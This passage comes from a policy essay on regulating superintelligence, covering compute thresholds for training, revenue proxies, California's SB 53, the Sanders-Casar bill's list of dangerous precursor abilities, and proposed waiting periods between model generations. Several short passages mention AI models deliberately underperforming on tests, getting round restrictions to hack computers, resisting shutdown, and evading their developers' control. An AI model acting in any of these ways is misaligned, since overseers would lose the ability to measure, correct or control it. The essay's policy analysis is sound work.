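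If judges used the federal meaning, the law would forbid nearly all AI, including spam filters. It would also forbid the testing that a safety law needs, because the government could not test a dangerous model without possessing one. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the standards agency revised the day after Trump's order, lists testing and evaluation among its "super intelligence efforts".

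Both real bills avoid these results by including their own definitions of "artificial superintelligence". The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines AI much as existing federal law does, and its definition of superintelligence covers only a small group of AI systems. If Congress ever put Trump's new name for AI into the statutes, the bill would be confusing to read, because it would regulate "artificial superintelligence" as one kind of "Super Intelligence".

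Separate definitions help less in a political debate. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams suggested he did not know the word had a specific meaning. A voter who heard both speeches could reasonably conclude that Sanders wanted to ban the technology Trump was promoting. Casar, however, said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

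### Applying a definition before the system exists

TechRadar pointed out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across a sufficiently broad range of abilities become unacceptable. They would also have to decide before the model is built, but testing whether a model exceeds people in most domains requires a finished one. By then the developer has already built what the law prohibits, perhaps without knowing in advance that it would qualify. A very capable model might also deliberately do badly on the tests. In the United States, a court can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

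The objection is strong against a ban that relies only on a definition of ability, but lawmakers regularly control the steps towards things that do not exist yet. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Inspectors do not have to wait for a finished bomb, because a weapons programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which they can measure. To control AI in the same way, lawmakers need a measurable proxy that usually comes before the danger.

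### Counting operations

The most popular proxy is the number of operations used in training, which is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed and the length of the run. If a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 10^19 a second and reach 10^24 in about 28 hours, 10^25 in 12 days and 10^26 in 116 days. The company knows roughly how many operations a run will use before it starts, and a regulator could too.

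| | Operations in training | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, 2025 | 10^24 | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra safety duties |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | 10^25 | Pause, then a charter |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Transparency duties, with more for large companies |
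| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10^26 | Compulsory testing |

If the unsold AI mathematician took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the European, Sanders-Casar and treaty thresholds would cover it, and the other two would not. Only the treaty would prohibit it based on training computation alone. European law presumes that a model above its threshold is risky but lets the developer argue otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information.

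The draft treaty, which the institute published in November 2025, is the main attempt to turn the Statement's demand into international rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips and prohibited large training runs. Countries would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about 10^15 operations a second each, 16 chips would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so a smaller cluster could not easily break the limit in secret. Governments could track chips this way even if they never agreed on a definition of superintelligence.

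Computing power is an imperfect proxy because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. Google DeepMind's Genewein and colleagues estimated that more efficient algorithms triple effective computing power every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.1 × 10^25, which is far below the Californian threshold and barely above the European one. To address this, the draft treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much harder to police than chips. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the energy secretary propose a new threshold, but the change takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution, and Congress may not keep up.

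A training threshold also doesn't cover what happens after training. A company could run ten million copies of a model just below the limit and let them work together, which is one route to Bostrom's collective superintelligence. It could also use a large model's answers to train a small one with little compute. And a huge model that only makes videos would face the same rules as one that writes cyberattacks.

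California added revenue as a second proxy. According to *Zooming In On AI* (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks only if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million the year before. The limit spares small firms the paperwork, but it makes the duty depend partly on sales. Safe Superintelligence, which has put research before sales, could train an enormous model without having to publish a framework, as long as its revenue stayed low.

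SB 53 describes the danger much better than it identifies which companies to regulate. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. One of the causes it lists is a model evading its developer's or user's control. Lawmakers can therefore address loss of control without deciding how intelligent the model is.

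In March 2026, a U.S. Senate (2026) draft used a cruder proxy, proposing a moratorium on building AI data centres and quoting the Statement among its reasons. The moratorium would be easy to enforce because construction is visible. But companies could keep training larger models in their existing data centres, while the moratorium could block a new one that only ran a hospital's existing software.

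### Dangerous abilities and speed limits

The precursor list in the Sanders-Casar bill is also a proxy, though a better indicator of what a model can do than computing power. But current models already have some of the listed traits. The sponsors wrote in a press release, quoted by Reason, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. If so, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems.

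Sanders would probably not mind that, since he wants a pause anyway. But the ban on precursors, unlike a pause, would not end once the new department has its rules. The sponsors' summary describes the department supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden trait. This could work for a specific behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, but it is hard to see how a developer could remove the ability to do AI research from a model that excels at programming and mathematics without ruining both skills.

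The word "greatly" would also cause arguments. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, and attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research. According to Reason, lawyers could dispute whether a doubling is great enough. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract Republicans. Reason notes that the original bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would need a definition.

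Amodei would regulate the speed of AI development but opposes a general pause. According to Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, Amodei announced on November 30 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. He also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

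A waiting period is easy to check and does not require a definition of superintelligence. If a laboratory needed 90 days to get from one model to a much stronger one, a 90-day wait would halve its pace from four generations a year to two. However, the law would have to specify what counts as "much stronger". A company could make ten successive improvements of 10% each, too small to trigger a wait, and end up with a model 2.6 times as strong. To prevent this, regulators would have to measure the total change since the last wait, which requires a general measure of ability.

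Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. One of them, a bipartisan discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let federal officials limit how fast capabilities or inputs grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, models would become about six times as capable in software development and twelve times as capable in cybersecurity over those 18 months. Fist and colleagues would set thresholds for automated AI research and encourage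 any company that crossed one to move resources to safer work. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

These proposals regulate how developers build more capable systems but don't set a point where they must stop. That suits Amodei, who wants time for testing, and OpenAI, which wants limits on superintelligence that change as safety improves. Sanders, however, wants a permanent limit. He can use proxies to catch developers early, but once his department starts granting charters, its officials will have to decide which systems are too capable to build at all. He still needs a definition of superintelligence, because officials can't make that decision from a chip count or a waiting period.
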